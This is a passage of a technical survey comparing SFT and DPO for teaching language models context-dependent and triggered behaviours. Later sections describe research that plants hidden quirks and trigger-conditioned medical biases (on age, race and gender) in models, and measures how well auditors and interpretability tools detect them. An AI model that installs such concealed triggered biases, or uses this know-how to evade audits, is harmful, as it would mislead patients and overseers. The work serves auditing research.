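This loss is lowest when d is 0, where it equals 0.693, the same as at the start of training. The model can therefore improve only by using the context. If A were the chosen answer in both contexts, raising d would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

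Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a large dataset on this principle. Each item has one prompt, two completions and two contexts that favour different completions. In one item, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The completion that covers nutrition and history is better if the context asks for nutritional facts and historical data, and the one that covers sales and supply chains is better if the context asks about the effect on the food industry. Some contexts are short criteria like these, while others describe the user's situation and leave the model to infer what the user needs.

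They fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 samples, a mixture of the reversal data and UltraFeedback. The table shows how often it ranked two completions correctly. The first two rows are test items from their own dataset. The third is Multifaceted Bench, whose preferences also depend strongly on context, and the last is a benchmark whose preferences mostly don't.

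| Test | With context, before training | With context, after training | Without context, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal data, short criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% | 51.1% |
| Reversal data, user situations | 74.9% | 96.2% | 51.1% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference Bench | 91.5% | 91.9% | 91.3% |

The last column shows how strongly each test depends on context. On Preference Bench, the model ranks 91.3% of pairs correctly without seeing the context, so a high score is weak evidence that it has learned to use context. On the reversal data, a model without the context can do no better than chance. The gain on Multifaceted Bench matters most because other researchers made that test, while the reversal items come from the same process as the training data.

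The trained reward model still didn't follow every context. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to prefer bad answers to pairs from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. A model that followed the instruction would disagree with the human preferences almost every time. Training on the reversal data lowered the reward model's agreement with them from 64.8% to 51.8%, so it weakened the model's usual preference but didn't reverse it.

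Such data are hard to design because each item needs two plausible contexts and two completions that fit them differently. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate 10,167 training items and 1,000 test items through a long series of prompts. People agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a check of 100 samples from each kind of context. To get such clear labels, the researchers accepted contexts that make the right choice fairly easy. A criterion that mentions economics, for example, may share words with the completion about economics. The results also don't show that a language model trained on these pairs would write different answers in different contexts, which is a harder task than ranking two finished answers.

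### Balancing resistance and acceptance

A dataset can also penalise an unconditional habit without repeating each pair in two contexts. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues do this by mixing dialogues in which the model should keep its answer with dialogues in which it should change it. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, starts with two small models discussing trivia questions. The researchers prompt the models to argue by logic, emotion or credibility, or to be stubborn or agreeable. Each turn branches into several possible replies, producing a tree of conversations up to four turns deep.

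Each reply scores a point if its answer is correct, plus the points of all the replies that follow from it. Two replies to the same conversation become a preference pair if they give different answers and have different scores. A reply that only says "I disagree" can therefore be chosen if it leads to correct answers later. Resisting examples were more common than accepting ones, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some resisting examples to balance the two. They first ran SFT on the chosen replies and then DPO on the pairs.

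They also trained some models only to accept corrections and others only to resist them. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on their evenly mixed test, averaged over three seeds, show what balanced training adds.

| Training | Keeps right answers | Accepts right corrections | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
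| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |

Resist-only training taught the model to refuse corrections in general. Balanced training made the model resist wrong corrections more than resist-only training did, without reducing acceptance of right ones. Accept-only training had little effect on this model, which already accepted most right corrections. On Llama-3.1-70B, accept-only training raised acceptance from 61.5% to 66.2% but lowered the share of right answers kept from 54.5% to 41.7%.

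Tests that measure only resistance would have hidden the difference between balanced and resist-only training. One such test measures how often a model adopts false claims that an adversary argues for over several turns. Llama-3.1-70B did so 60.8% of the time before training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resist-only training. The resist-only model therefore looked best, even though it had lost most of its ability to accept corrections. Another test follows each answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The resist-only model's accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%, but the untrained model had started at 73.1%. Some resist-only runs had produced models that refused to answer questions. After balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

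The dataset had only 3,554 training examples, and dialogues between models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were good enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model. But the method needs questions with known answers, because the scores depend on them. The results support using balanced data, but they can't show whether DPO was necessary, because every trained model went through both SFT and DPO.

### The same pair under four hints

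Selective context preference optimisation (SCOPE), Sun and colleagues' training method, keeps the DPO loss and changes only the preference pairs. It uses the same four versions of each question as their test: no added context, a misleading hint, a correct hint and irrelevant text. For each question, the rejected completion is the model's own wrong answer after a misleading hint, and the chosen completion is a correct answer, usually the one the model gave without a hint. The same two completions appear after all four versions of the prompt, in equal proportions.

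Unlike the pizza item, these pairs never reverse, since the correct answer stays correct whatever the hint. The relation between the hint and the chosen answer changes instead. Suppose that the model's log-odds for the correct answer over the wrong one are

c + h × t

where t is 1 if the hint supports the correct answer, −1 if it supports the wrong one, and 0 if there is no hint or an irrelevant one. The weight c is the model's own preference for the correct answer, and h is its tendency to follow hints.

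If both weights start at zero, training on misleading hints alone raises c and lowers h by equal amounts. When the model reaches 98% accuracy after misleading hints, its accuracy is 88% with no hint and only 50% after correct hints, because it has learned to oppose hints. This would explain why DPO on misleading prompts alone made Llama-3.2-3B so much worse after correct hints. Pairs with correct hints raise h as much as pairs with misleading hints lower it, so training on all four versions in equal numbers raises only c.

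DPO's use of a reference may help here, because every pair starts with a margin of zero even if the base model already follows hints, so the updates to h still cancel. SFT makes larger updates where the correct answer is less likely, which is after misleading hints, so it would lower h and make the model less responsive to good hints too. Sun and colleagues compared the two methods by applying SFT to the same prompts and chosen completions. They also tried, without any training, a warning in the prompt that added context may be unreliable. The table gives accuracy on their 1,000 test questions.

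| Method | Qwen3-4B, no hint | Qwen3-4B, misleading | Qwen3-4B, correct | Llama-3.2-3B, no hint | Llama-3.2-3B, misleading | Llama-3.2-3B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% |
| Warning in prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% |
| DPO, misleading only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% |
| SFT, four versions | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% |
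| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% |

SCOPE made the models about as resistant to misleading hints as the other methods did, and it was the only method that didn't lower accuracy after correct hints. On Llama, a correct hint raised accuracy by 9.0 points before training, by 8.0 after SCOPE and by 6.0 after SFT, as the argument about h predicts. On Qwen, the corresponding gains were 3.6, 3.1 and 3.3 points, so the pattern doesn't hold there. Each method had only one training seed, and differences of a point or two are within the uncertainty of the test. The warning produced nearly the same resistance without any training data.

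In further runs on Qwen, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the design. Without the pairs for correct hints, accuracy after correct hints fell from 98.1% to 96.6%. Replacing the matched pairs with unmatched or random ones had a larger effect, lowering accuracy after misleading hints from 80.7% to 72.7%. Keeping the question and the two completions fixed while the hint changes therefore seems to matter more than including any single version of the prompt.

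SCOPE can only use questions that the model gets wrong after a misleading hint but can also answer correctly. Of 5,000 source questions, Sun and colleagues could use 1,393 for Qwen and 2,360 for Llama. Each question had four versions, so these yielded 5,572 and 9,440 preference pairs. Sun and colleagues had to repeat the search for each model because the rejected answers are that model's own mistakes.

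The training carried over unevenly to other tests. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, Llama's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 90.7%, though DPO on misleading prompts alone did nearly as well, at 90.0%. On questions where the user states a mistaken belief, Llama followed the user 14.3% of the time before SCOPE and 14.0% afterwards, and Qwen's rate stayed at 18.0%.

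## How can the two objectives be compared fairly?

If a model trained with DPO follows its trigger better than one trained with SFT, the cause may be the loss, or it may be more training, different data, better settings or a luckier seed. Ruling out these other causes takes some care, because DPO needs two completions per prompt, has an extra setting, beta, and usually works best at a different learning rate from SFT.

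### The starting checkpoint

Both runs should start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. Developers often run SFT first and DPO second, but comparing the models from before and after the DPO stage would be unfair because the second model has had extra training, and extra training of any kind might have produced part of its advantage.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The table shows each strategy's best accuracy on 40,430 question pairs.

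| Training | Epochs before the best result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9 | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 7 | 89.46% |
| SFT for 3 epochs, then DPO | 3 + 9 | 89.77% |
| SFT for 9 epochs, then DPO | 9 + 5 | 90.05% |

The winning model trained for 14 epochs, but the SFT-only run stopped after 10, so we don't know what four more epochs of SFT would have done. A fairer test would continue training from the nine-epoch SFT checkpoint twice, once with DPO and once with more SFT, for the same number of epochs. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print also leaves out the reference model, so it isn't clear that they tested the standard method.

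A model's label can also omit a training stage. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer questions in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. They added about 2,800 expert-curated answers and 5,400 preference pairs to its much larger training data. Their "SFT-Only" model received the new answers but still went through DPO on roughly 190,000 other pairs. Comparing it with their "SFT+DPO" model therefore measures what the new pairs add, as intended, rather than what DPO adds to SFT.

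### The data and the amount of training

The simplest way to match the data is to build both datasets from the same pairs, giving SFT each prompt with its chosen completion and DPO the whole pair. DPO still gets more text, because the pair includes the rejected completion, and it processes the prompt twice, once with each completion. With a 200-token prompt and 50-token completions, SFT processes 250 tokens per example and DPO processes 500. DPO's reference model has to process those 500 tokens as well. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) reports that DPO took 3.6 times as much computation as SFT when training Llama-3.1-8B on tutoring conversations.

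Researchers can train both methods on the same prompts for the same number of epochs, or give them equal computation, but not both, because DPO uses more computation per prompt. With equal computation, SFT therefore sees each prompt more often. Matching prompts and epochs is better for finding out what the rejected completions contribute, while matching computation matters more to a developer with a fixed budget. An additional SFT run, with more epochs to match DPO's computation, would allow both comparisons.

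*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak et al., 2025) compared several ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct express a chosen emotion. The model expressed the right emotion in 73.5% of its open-ended answers after SFT and 57.8% after DPO. This 15.7-point gap can't be attributed to the loss, because the data and the number of training steps also differed. The SFT model trained for 2,048 steps on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, while the DPO model trained for 128 steps on a different dataset of labelled user posts. The paper presented the most representative results for each kind of method, which is useful for someone choosing between complete training setups.

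The choice between LoRA and adjusting all the weights can matter more than the loss. Feng and Yang tried both:

| | SFT | DPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 89.87% | 90.05% |
| LoRA | 87.70% | 88.48% |

Switching from SFT to DPO changed accuracy by less than a point in each row, while switching from LoRA to training all the weights changed it by 1.6 to 2.2 points. SFT on all the weights would therefore appear 1.4 points better than DPO with LoRA, while DPO on all the weights would appear 2.4 points better than SFT with LoRA.

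Batch size, the number of examples in each update, needs to match for a similar reason. Two runs can use the same number of examples but update the weights a different number of times. One pass through 2,560 examples gives 160 updates with a batch size of 16, but only 20 with a batch size of 128.

### Why an equal learning rate is not a fair one

Giving both losses the same learning rate does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the same rate can change the model much more under one loss than under the other.

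In plain gradient descent, each weight moves by the learning rate times its gradient. With a beta of 0.1, DPO's gradient from the chosen completion starts at a twentieth of SFT's, so at the same learning rate DPO's first steps would be roughly a twentieth as large.

Most developers use Adam or a close variant of it, which rescales the gradients. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v. It then moves the weight by

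learning rate × m / √v

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that a weight's gradient is 1 under SFT and 0.05 under DPO, and that the learning rate is 0.0001. On the first update m / √v is 1 in both cases, so both losses move the weight by 0.0001. Adam has removed the difference in scale. It also removes most of the effect that beta would otherwise have on the size of the first updates.

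Moving the weights by the same amount can change behaviour by different amounts under the two objectives. In DPO's gradient, much of what the preferred and rejected completions share cancels out. Adam scales up what remains, so the whole step goes into separating the two completions. Under SFT, much of the step may go into making ordinary words and phrasing more likely. The objectives also differ over the course of a run, because DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the margins grow. Adam's running averages lag behind this change, so the steps first shrink and may later recover.

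According to Feng and Pilanci, developers typically use about a tenth of the SFT learning rate for DPO and about a hundredth for ORPO. The invented results below show what can happen if researchers ignore these differences. Each score is the share of prompts on which the model behaves correctly. Half the prompts are triggered and half are counterfactual, so a model that ignores the trigger scores 50%.

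| Learning rate | SFT | DPO | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 51% | 64% | DPO by 13 points |
| 0.00001 | 66% | 82% | DPO by 16 points |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 55% | SFT by 28 points |

Researchers who tested only one of these rates would report a clear winner, but the winner would depend on the rate. At their best rates, the two methods practically tie, scoring 83% and 82%. A fixed ratio between the two rates, such as a tenth, would be better than equal rates, but the right ratio varies with the model, the data and the batch size. It is safer to search over several rates for each loss, as Wang, Bau and Wallace did when they planted the medical biases.

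### An equal tuning budget

Each method's settings should be tuned with equal effort. Feng and Pilanci's results include an extreme case of a badly tuned baseline. They compared several preference methods on Llama-3.2-3B by how often a judge model preferred each one's answers to those of a fixed competitor. DPO won between 58% and 68% of these comparisons, depending on the training data. SimPO won 10% and 18% on two of the datasets and none on the other two. Feng and Pilanci think SimPO's heavy dependence on tuning probably held it back, so these figures are weak evidence of how good the method can be.

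Milder cases are harder to spot. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried SFT learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.001 and found that 0.0001 consistently worked best. For DPO, they fixed beta at 0.1, following earlier studies, and varied the number of training steps. They found DPO unstable and its effects unpredictable. This may be how DPO behaves on their task, but an unsuitable learning rate or beta could cause the same problems. Feng and Yang tuned DPO, but only from the checkpoint after nine epochs of SFT. They then used the same settings for DPO from scratch and after three epochs, which favours running DPO after nine epochs.

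Equal effort is hard to define because DPO has more hyperparameters to tune. If researchers try five learning rates for SFT, and the same number of learning rates with four values of beta for DPO, they train 5 SFT models and 20 DPO models. Suppose all these settings are equally good and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best SFT score would be about 2.3 points above the true average, and the best DPO score about 3.7 points above it. DPO would appear better by 1.4 points only because the researchers trained more DPO models.

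Giving both objectives the same number of tuning runs removes this advantage, though DPO's settings are then searched more sparsely. Researchers can also reduce the problem by choosing settings on one set of prompts, retraining with new seeds, and reporting results on other prompts. Feng and Yang instead report the best accuracy on the same question pairs they used to choose their checkpoints.

### Seeds, prompts and repeated judgements

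A difference between two models can come from the training run, the choice of test prompts, the randomness of the generated answers or the opinions of the judges. Repeating one of these doesn't show how much the results vary with the others.

For training runs, the remedy is several seeds per setting. Suppose that runs with identical settings differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that researchers train three models with each loss. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

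4 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 3.3 points

so a gap of 5 points would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Feng and Yang ran each strategy once on the question pairs and, for this reason, treat their differences of under 0.6 points as descriptive. On another task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, they scored each trained model 20 times with different random seeds for the generated text. That shows how much one model's answers vary. It doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced a similar model.

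A fair comparison should account for repeated judgements of the same prompt, because they may not be independent. Sencar and colleagues had three experts compare the SFT-Only and SFT+DPO models on 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Of the 450 judgements, 126 (28.0%) favoured SFT+DPO and 94 (20.9%) favoured SFT-Only, while the rest were ties or cases where both answers failed. If the judgements were independent, a split at least this favourable to SFT+DPO would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

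But three judgements of the same two answers are not independent, because one unusually good answer can win all three. Sencar and colleagues therefore tested the majority verdict for each prompt instead. The probability of such a result by chance rose to 16.6%, so they call the benefit of the new pairs inconclusive.

This test is cautious, perhaps overly so. The experts agreed on this comparison barely more often than chance, so their judgements may have been closer to independent than usual. Taking the majority vote also discards information, because a quarter of the prompts had no majority and were dropped. An alternative is to keep every judgement and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, each with its three judgements. Either way, the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of prompts. Asking ten experts about the same 150 prompts would give a better measurement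 of those prompts, but would reveal little about how the models handle others.

### Matching settings or matching outcomes

The controls so far match what goes into training. Researchers can instead adjust each method until the models show the behaviour equally often, then compare the models on something else.

Comparing the methods after equal training and comparing them at equal strength of behaviour can give opposite answers about which leaks less. Suppose that after two epochs an SFT model has an r of 90% and an r_c of 30%, and a DPO model has an r of 70% and an r_c of 20%. DPO leaks less after equal training. But after one epoch the SFT model may have had an r of 70% and an r_c of only 10%, in which case SFT leaks less at the same strength of behaviour. More training often raises both rates, so a method can appear to leak less only because it has taught the behaviour less strongly.

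Matching outcomes can't show which method teaches a behaviour more strongly, because the researchers have deliberately removed that difference. It also leaves the methods with different learning rates and amounts of data, which might affect whatever the researchers compare next. Two models with the same average rate, such as 30%, may also show the behaviour on different prompts.

### Sixty-one models with matched behaviour

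Szablewski and colleagues, who trained the models that favour Italian food, matched outcomes on a large scale to find out whether model organisms are a fair test of interpretability methods. If one way of training makes a behaviour unusually easy to detect inside the model, an interpretability method could do well on such organisms and still fail on behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

They planted three behaviours, which they call quirks. Two are the preference for Italian food and the habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For the third, they taught models eight false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F instead of 350°F.

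Six of their seven training methods start from a finished assistant model. Two use DPO on preference pairs, two use SFT on the same prompts and chosen completions, and two train on invented documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that express the quirk indirectly. In each group of two, one method uses only the quirk data and the other adds an equal amount of unrelated data.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, teaches the quirk during the model's original post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. This is possible for OLMo-2-1B because its developers published all its training data. Szablewski and colleagues went back to the checkpoint before OLMo's DPO stage and repeated that stage on about 378,000 pairs, changing or adding fewer than 2.5% of them to teach the quirk.

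Training a model for each combination of three quirks, seven methods and two base models (OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) produced 42 models. Another 14 models repeat the OLMo cake runs with the training data in two other orders, and 5 more learned the submarine quirk from newly generated data.

They matched the models by adjusting the learning rate and the number of training examples until each method gave about the same r on validation prompts. They then measured r on 435 new prompts. Nearly all the models in the main comparison were within 6 points of the integrated DPO model for the same quirk and base model. The exceptions were two OLMo models that had learned the cake facts from documents, which were 6.2 and 7.2 points lower. The table shows the settings and results for DPO and SFT without unrelated data, with learning rates in millionths.

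| Base model and quirk | DPO pairs | DPO rate | DPO r | SFT examples | SFT rate | SFT r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, cakes | 2,688 | 10 | 28.5% | 3,584 | 10 | 30.6% |
| OLMo, Italian food | 2,560 | 2.5 | 14.5% | 1,632 | 10 | 11.3% |
| OLMo, submarines | 368 | 10 | 74.9% | 1,040 | 10 | 75.2% |
| Gemma, cakes | 384 | 10 | 29.9% | 2,700 | 10 | 28.7% |
| Gemma, Italian food | 2,816 | 2.5 | 9.2% | 256 | 10 | 12.9% |
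| Gemma, submarines | 304 | 2.5 | 74.3% | 240 | 10 | 73.6% |

Using equal settings for SFT and DPO would have made these models very different. To teach Gemma the cake facts at the same learning rate, Szablewski and colleagues used seven times as many examples with SFT as with DPO. If they had given both methods 384 examples, SFT would probably have looked much weaker. When they trained Gemma on Italian food, DPO used eleven times as many examples as SFT, but its batches were eight times as large, so DPO made 22 updates and SFT made 16. These settings produced a match, but smaller amounts of data might have worked too.

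The 6-point limit gives a looser match for rare behaviours, because six points is half of an r of 12% but only a small part of an r of 80%. Among the OLMo models that favour Italian food, r ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%. The untrained model's r was 3.0%, so the strongest model had gained nearly twice as much as the weakest. The language model that judged the answers was also less reliable on this quirk, agreeing with the known labels 88.6% of the time, compared with about 99% on the other two quirks.

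Changing the order of the data also made the match less exact. For DPO on the cake facts with unrelated data mixed in, r was 29.7%, 24.1% and 23.0% across the three orders. Some of this spread comes from testing on only 435 prompts, but it suggests that researchers should match average results over several runs rather than those of single models.

Leakage onto general prompts averaged 0.14% and never exceeded 1.0% in the main comparison. Adding up the published rates for the six quirk and base-model combinations gives 7 leaks in 12,000 answers for DPO applied to finished models and 22 in 12,000 for SFT on the same kind of data. DPO may therefore leak less at a similar strength of behaviour. But the counts are tiny, and each quirk's models answered the same 1,000 prompts, so a few odd prompts could account for much of the difference.

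### What still differed between the matched models

Szablewski and colleagues then tried to find the quirks with four interpretability methods:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- Activation steering exaggerates the internal difference between the trained model and an earlier one, to see whether the quirk appears in the text.
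- The logit lens translates the activity in each layer into the words that it makes most likely.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information.

For steering and the two lenses, Szablewski and colleagues measured internal activity on 10,000 general prompts and answers, without removing any that touched on the quirks. The oracles examined activity on prompts that don't trigger the quirks, and the steered models answered prompts unrelated to cakes, food or the military. For the oracles and steering, a language model that had not been told the quirk tried to identify it from the results. As a check, it also tried to identify the quirk from ordinary answers alone, and mostly failed. It succeeded for the OLMo models trained on documents about submarines, so Szablewski and colleagues left all the document-trained submarine models out of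 the main comparison.

Matching r did not make the quirks equally easy to find. With activation oracles, an average of 41.1% of attempts across the trained models found the right quirk, compared with 10.8% for integrated DPO. With both oracles and steering, integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest success rate for nearly every quirk and base model. The logit lens gave one exception, for the Italian food quirk.

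The other DPO models used the same loss, so the loss alone does not explain this result. Integrated DPO differs from them in its starting checkpoint, its hundreds of thousands of ordinary pairs and its larger batches. Mixing in unrelated data does not seem to explain the result by itself either. In eight OLMo comparisons with activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

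SFT and DPO on finished models had no stable ranking either. The method that left the quirk most visible varied by quirk, and sometimes by base model. Rankings on OLMo and Gemma were similar for Italian food with oracles and steering, but substantially different for the cake facts. At a similar r, models that learned the submarine quirk from wholly generated conversations were also generally harder to interpret than those that learned it from adapted real ones.

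An experiment with distillation shows how much can depend on the text. In distillation, a trained model, the teacher, writes answers, and a fresh model, the student, learns from them. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students with SFT, always using a different base model from the teacher's, and again aimed to match r. Activation oracles found the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained teachers, compared with the 41.1% for models trained directly. The students' results varied with how their teachers had learned the quirk:

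| How the teacher learned | Quirk found in its students |
|---|---|
| DPO | 5.6% |
| SFT on conversations | 28.9% |
| SFT on documents | 21.7% |

All the students learned through the same loss, SFT, but the success rate differed fivefold depending on whether their teachers had learned through DPO or from conversations. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data are stylistically unnatural and leave detectable traces, whereas a teacher expresses the quirk in its ordinary style. If so, researchers who compare SFT and DPO using text from different sources could mistake an effect of the writing style for an effect of the loss.

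The random order of the training data probably doesn't explain the differences between methods. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models with two other orders, the interpretability results hardly changed. However, they had the resources to check only one quirk, and the tools rarely found that quirk in any model, so any effect of data order would be harder to detect.

The models have only about a billion parameters, and the quirks are harmless and simple. Larger models, or behaviours such as deception, might give different results. Szablewski and colleagues also matched each quirk at only one level of r, so they can't tell how the differences between training methods would change if the quirks were stronger or weaker. They recommend training each set of models at several matched levels.

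## What happens when both objectives are used to install the same triggered behaviour?

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO on a triggered behaviour. They planted the same three biases in medical models with both losses, starting from the same base model, and measured r and r_c for every run. They recommend DPO because its models kept more of the base model's medical accuracy. However, their DPO runs also included an SFT loss and mostly used lower learning rates, so the preference comparison may not be the reason these models kept more accuracy.

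### Three biases in medical questions

The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows each bias, the base model's rates, and the thresholds a run had to meet to count as successful.

| Bias | Trigger | Trained behaviour | Base r | Base r_c | Lowest r allowed | Highest r_c allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Patient is 19, 23 or 28 | Choose aggressive treatment | 29.6% | 22.8% | 60% | 30% |
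| Race | Patient is Asian | Choose a low dose or mild drug | 25.6% | 24.4% | 60% | 30% |
| Gender | Patient is a woman | Diagnose rheumatoid arthritis | 4.4% | 2.4% | 75% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues drew their test questions from four public collections of multiple-choice medical exams, about 17,400 questions in total. Few of these questions could test the biases without changes. Exam questions rarely state a patient's race, so the researchers inserted it, and they added rheumatoid arthritis as an option to diagnostic questions that lacked it. For age and race, a language model scored every option for aggressiveness or dosing intensity to identify the biased one. The final test for each bias had 50 triggered and 50 counterfactual questions.

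GPT-5.2 wrote the 1,500 triggered and 500 counterfactual training cases for each bias. The biased option was medically correct in half of the triggered cases. A model could have succeeded by choosing the medically correct answer and ignoring the patient's age, race or gender if the biased option had always been correct, and would have learned to disregard the medical evidence if it had never been. About 750 of the 2,000 examples still taught a wrong answer, so some loss of medical accuracy was likely under either objective.

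GPT-5.2 based the training cases on sample questions from the same pool as the test questions, so the training cases probably resemble the test cases more than cases from new patients would. Both methods had this advantage.

The training completions contained only the answer, but at test time Wang and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step first. The bias therefore had to persist through reasoning, which the training data did not include.

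Wang and colleagues used the same LoRA set-up, batch size of 8 and learning-rate schedule for SFT and DPO, and computed both losses only on the completions. For DPO, they set beta to 0.05 and added a likelihood term with a weight of 0.5. They searched different learning rates for each loss because they found that the two work in different ranges. The table gives the rates in millionths.

| Bias | SFT rates | SFT epochs | DPO rates | DPO epochs |
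|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 100, 200, 500, 1,000 | 2, 3, 5 | 10, 20, 50, 100 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Race | 100, 200, 500 | 2, 3 | 50, 100 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Gender | 100, 200, 500 | 2, 3 | 10, 20, 50 | 2, 3 |

Each method therefore had 12 settings for age and 6 for each of the other biases. With three seeds per setting, this made 72 runs per method.

### How often the runs succeeded

| Bias | SFT runs that met both thresholds | DPO runs that met both thresholds |
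|---|---|---|
| Age | 9 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Race | 7 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Gender | 8 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

DPO succeeded more often than SFT on race and gender, and about equally often on age. But success rates depend on the settings tried as well as the loss. On race, DPO had only two learning rates, both near the top of its range, and could train for up to five epochs, while SFT had three learning rates and trained for at most three epochs. Wang and colleagues chose these ranges after experimenting with the age bias. If one of SFT's three rates was unsuitable, the third of SFT runs that used it would lower SFT's overall success rate without affecting its results at the best rate.

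The age bias was hard to confine to its trigger. In a smaller experiment with one run per setting, r averaged 62.7% for DPO on age, above the threshold, but r_c averaged 33.7%, above the limit. On race, r rose from 25.6% to 64.7% while r_c barely changed, from 24.4% to 26.0%. The gender bias was the best confined, with an r of 85.7% and an r_c of 2.3%. Age may be harder because it is a matter of degree. Patients aged 28 and 35 are medically alike, and the model has to learn the cutoff for "young" from three ages. Wang and colleagues tabulate these averages only for DPO, so the success counts are the only way to compare how well the two methods taught the condition.

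Chance also affects which runs succeed, because each rate is measured on 50 questions. A model whose true r is exactly 60% would miss the age threshold in about 44% of such tests. The 5% limit for gender allows at most two leaks in 50 answers. A model with a true leak rate of 8% would stay within that limit about 23% of the time, so some successful models may leak more than 5% of the time.

### What the successful models kept

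Wang and colleagues tested each model on 100 general medical questions and divided its accuracy by the base model's, capping the ratio at 1. The table shows the averages for the successful runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Bias | SFT | DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.741 ± 0.073 | 0.875 ± 0.035 | 0.134 |
| Race | 0.891 ± 0.058 | 0.988 ± 0.012 | 0.097 |
| Gender | 0.791 ± 0.071 | 0.960 ± 0.021 | 0.169 |

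If the base model answered 60 of the 100 questions correctly, SFT on the age bias would have reduced the number of correct answers by about 16, and DPO by about 8. Capping scores at 1 probably makes the difference look slightly too small. The cap removes lucky results above 1, which are more likely for DPO because its models are closer to the base model's accuracy.

On general knowledge, DPO led by only 0.015 to 0.032 on a similar scale. Conversation scores were nearly equal. The researchers also tested how natural the models' reasoning was by asking a judge model to distinguish their solutions to mathematics problems from the base model's. DPO's solutions were somewhat harder to distinguish. Both methods scored near the best possible value on a fifth measure, which checked whether the model's internal activity revealed the purpose of the training. Wang and colleagues average all five measures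 into one score, and medical accuracy accounts for two-thirds to four-fifths of DPO's lead on that score.

These averages include only successful runs, so neither method appears less damaging because some of its models never learned the bias. But the thresholds set a minimum for r and no maximum. If the successful SFT models showed the bias in 85% of triggered cases and the DPO models in 65%, SFT's greater loss of accuracy might result from a stronger bias. This objection applies less to the *Model Organism Lottery* models, because the researchers matched r using both a minimum and a maximum. When Wang and colleagues tested 19 of these models, a randomly chosen DPO model had a 90% chance of scoring higher on general knowledge than a randomly chosen SFT model trained on the same quirk. However, some of those SFT models had learned from documents, and three of the nine DPO models had learned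 their quirk during the original post-training.

Leakage could also explain part of the lost accuracy. A model that slightly favours aggressive treatment for everyone can stay within an r_c of 30% and still get ordinary treatment questions wrong. If the SFT models stayed within the limits but leaked more than the DPO models, they would lose more accuracy for that reason alone.

To see whether retained ability affects auditing, Wang and colleagues asked another language model to audit every successful model and find its planted bias. It found the race bias most easily and the age bias least. This order matched how often the models openly used the patient's group in their reasoning when they chose the biased answer (79% of the time for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age). The link with retained ability depended on the bias. An interpretability tool revealed more about the bias in race models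 with higher medical accuracy, but less in gender models with better conversation scores.

### Mixing in chat data and merging back

Wang and colleagues also trained versions with an equal amount of ordinary chat data mixed in. Mixing made the models' reasoning easier to tell from the base model's in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the chat data. With one dataset, 11.1% of the DPO models' mathematics solutions contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. The researchers advise against mixing unless there is another reason for it.

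Medical accuracy may be such a reason. Adding chat data raised DPO's accuracy on all three biases (on age, from 0.875 to 0.935). It also raised SFT's accuracy on gender from 0.791 to 0.957, almost equal to DPO without chat data. SFT's accuracy fell slightly on age and race, although only three runs with chat data succeeded on each. So, at least for the gender bias, the objective alone doesn't determine SFT's loss of accuracy, because changing the data nearly removed it.

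Merging averages the weights of the trained model and the base model:

W = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_trained

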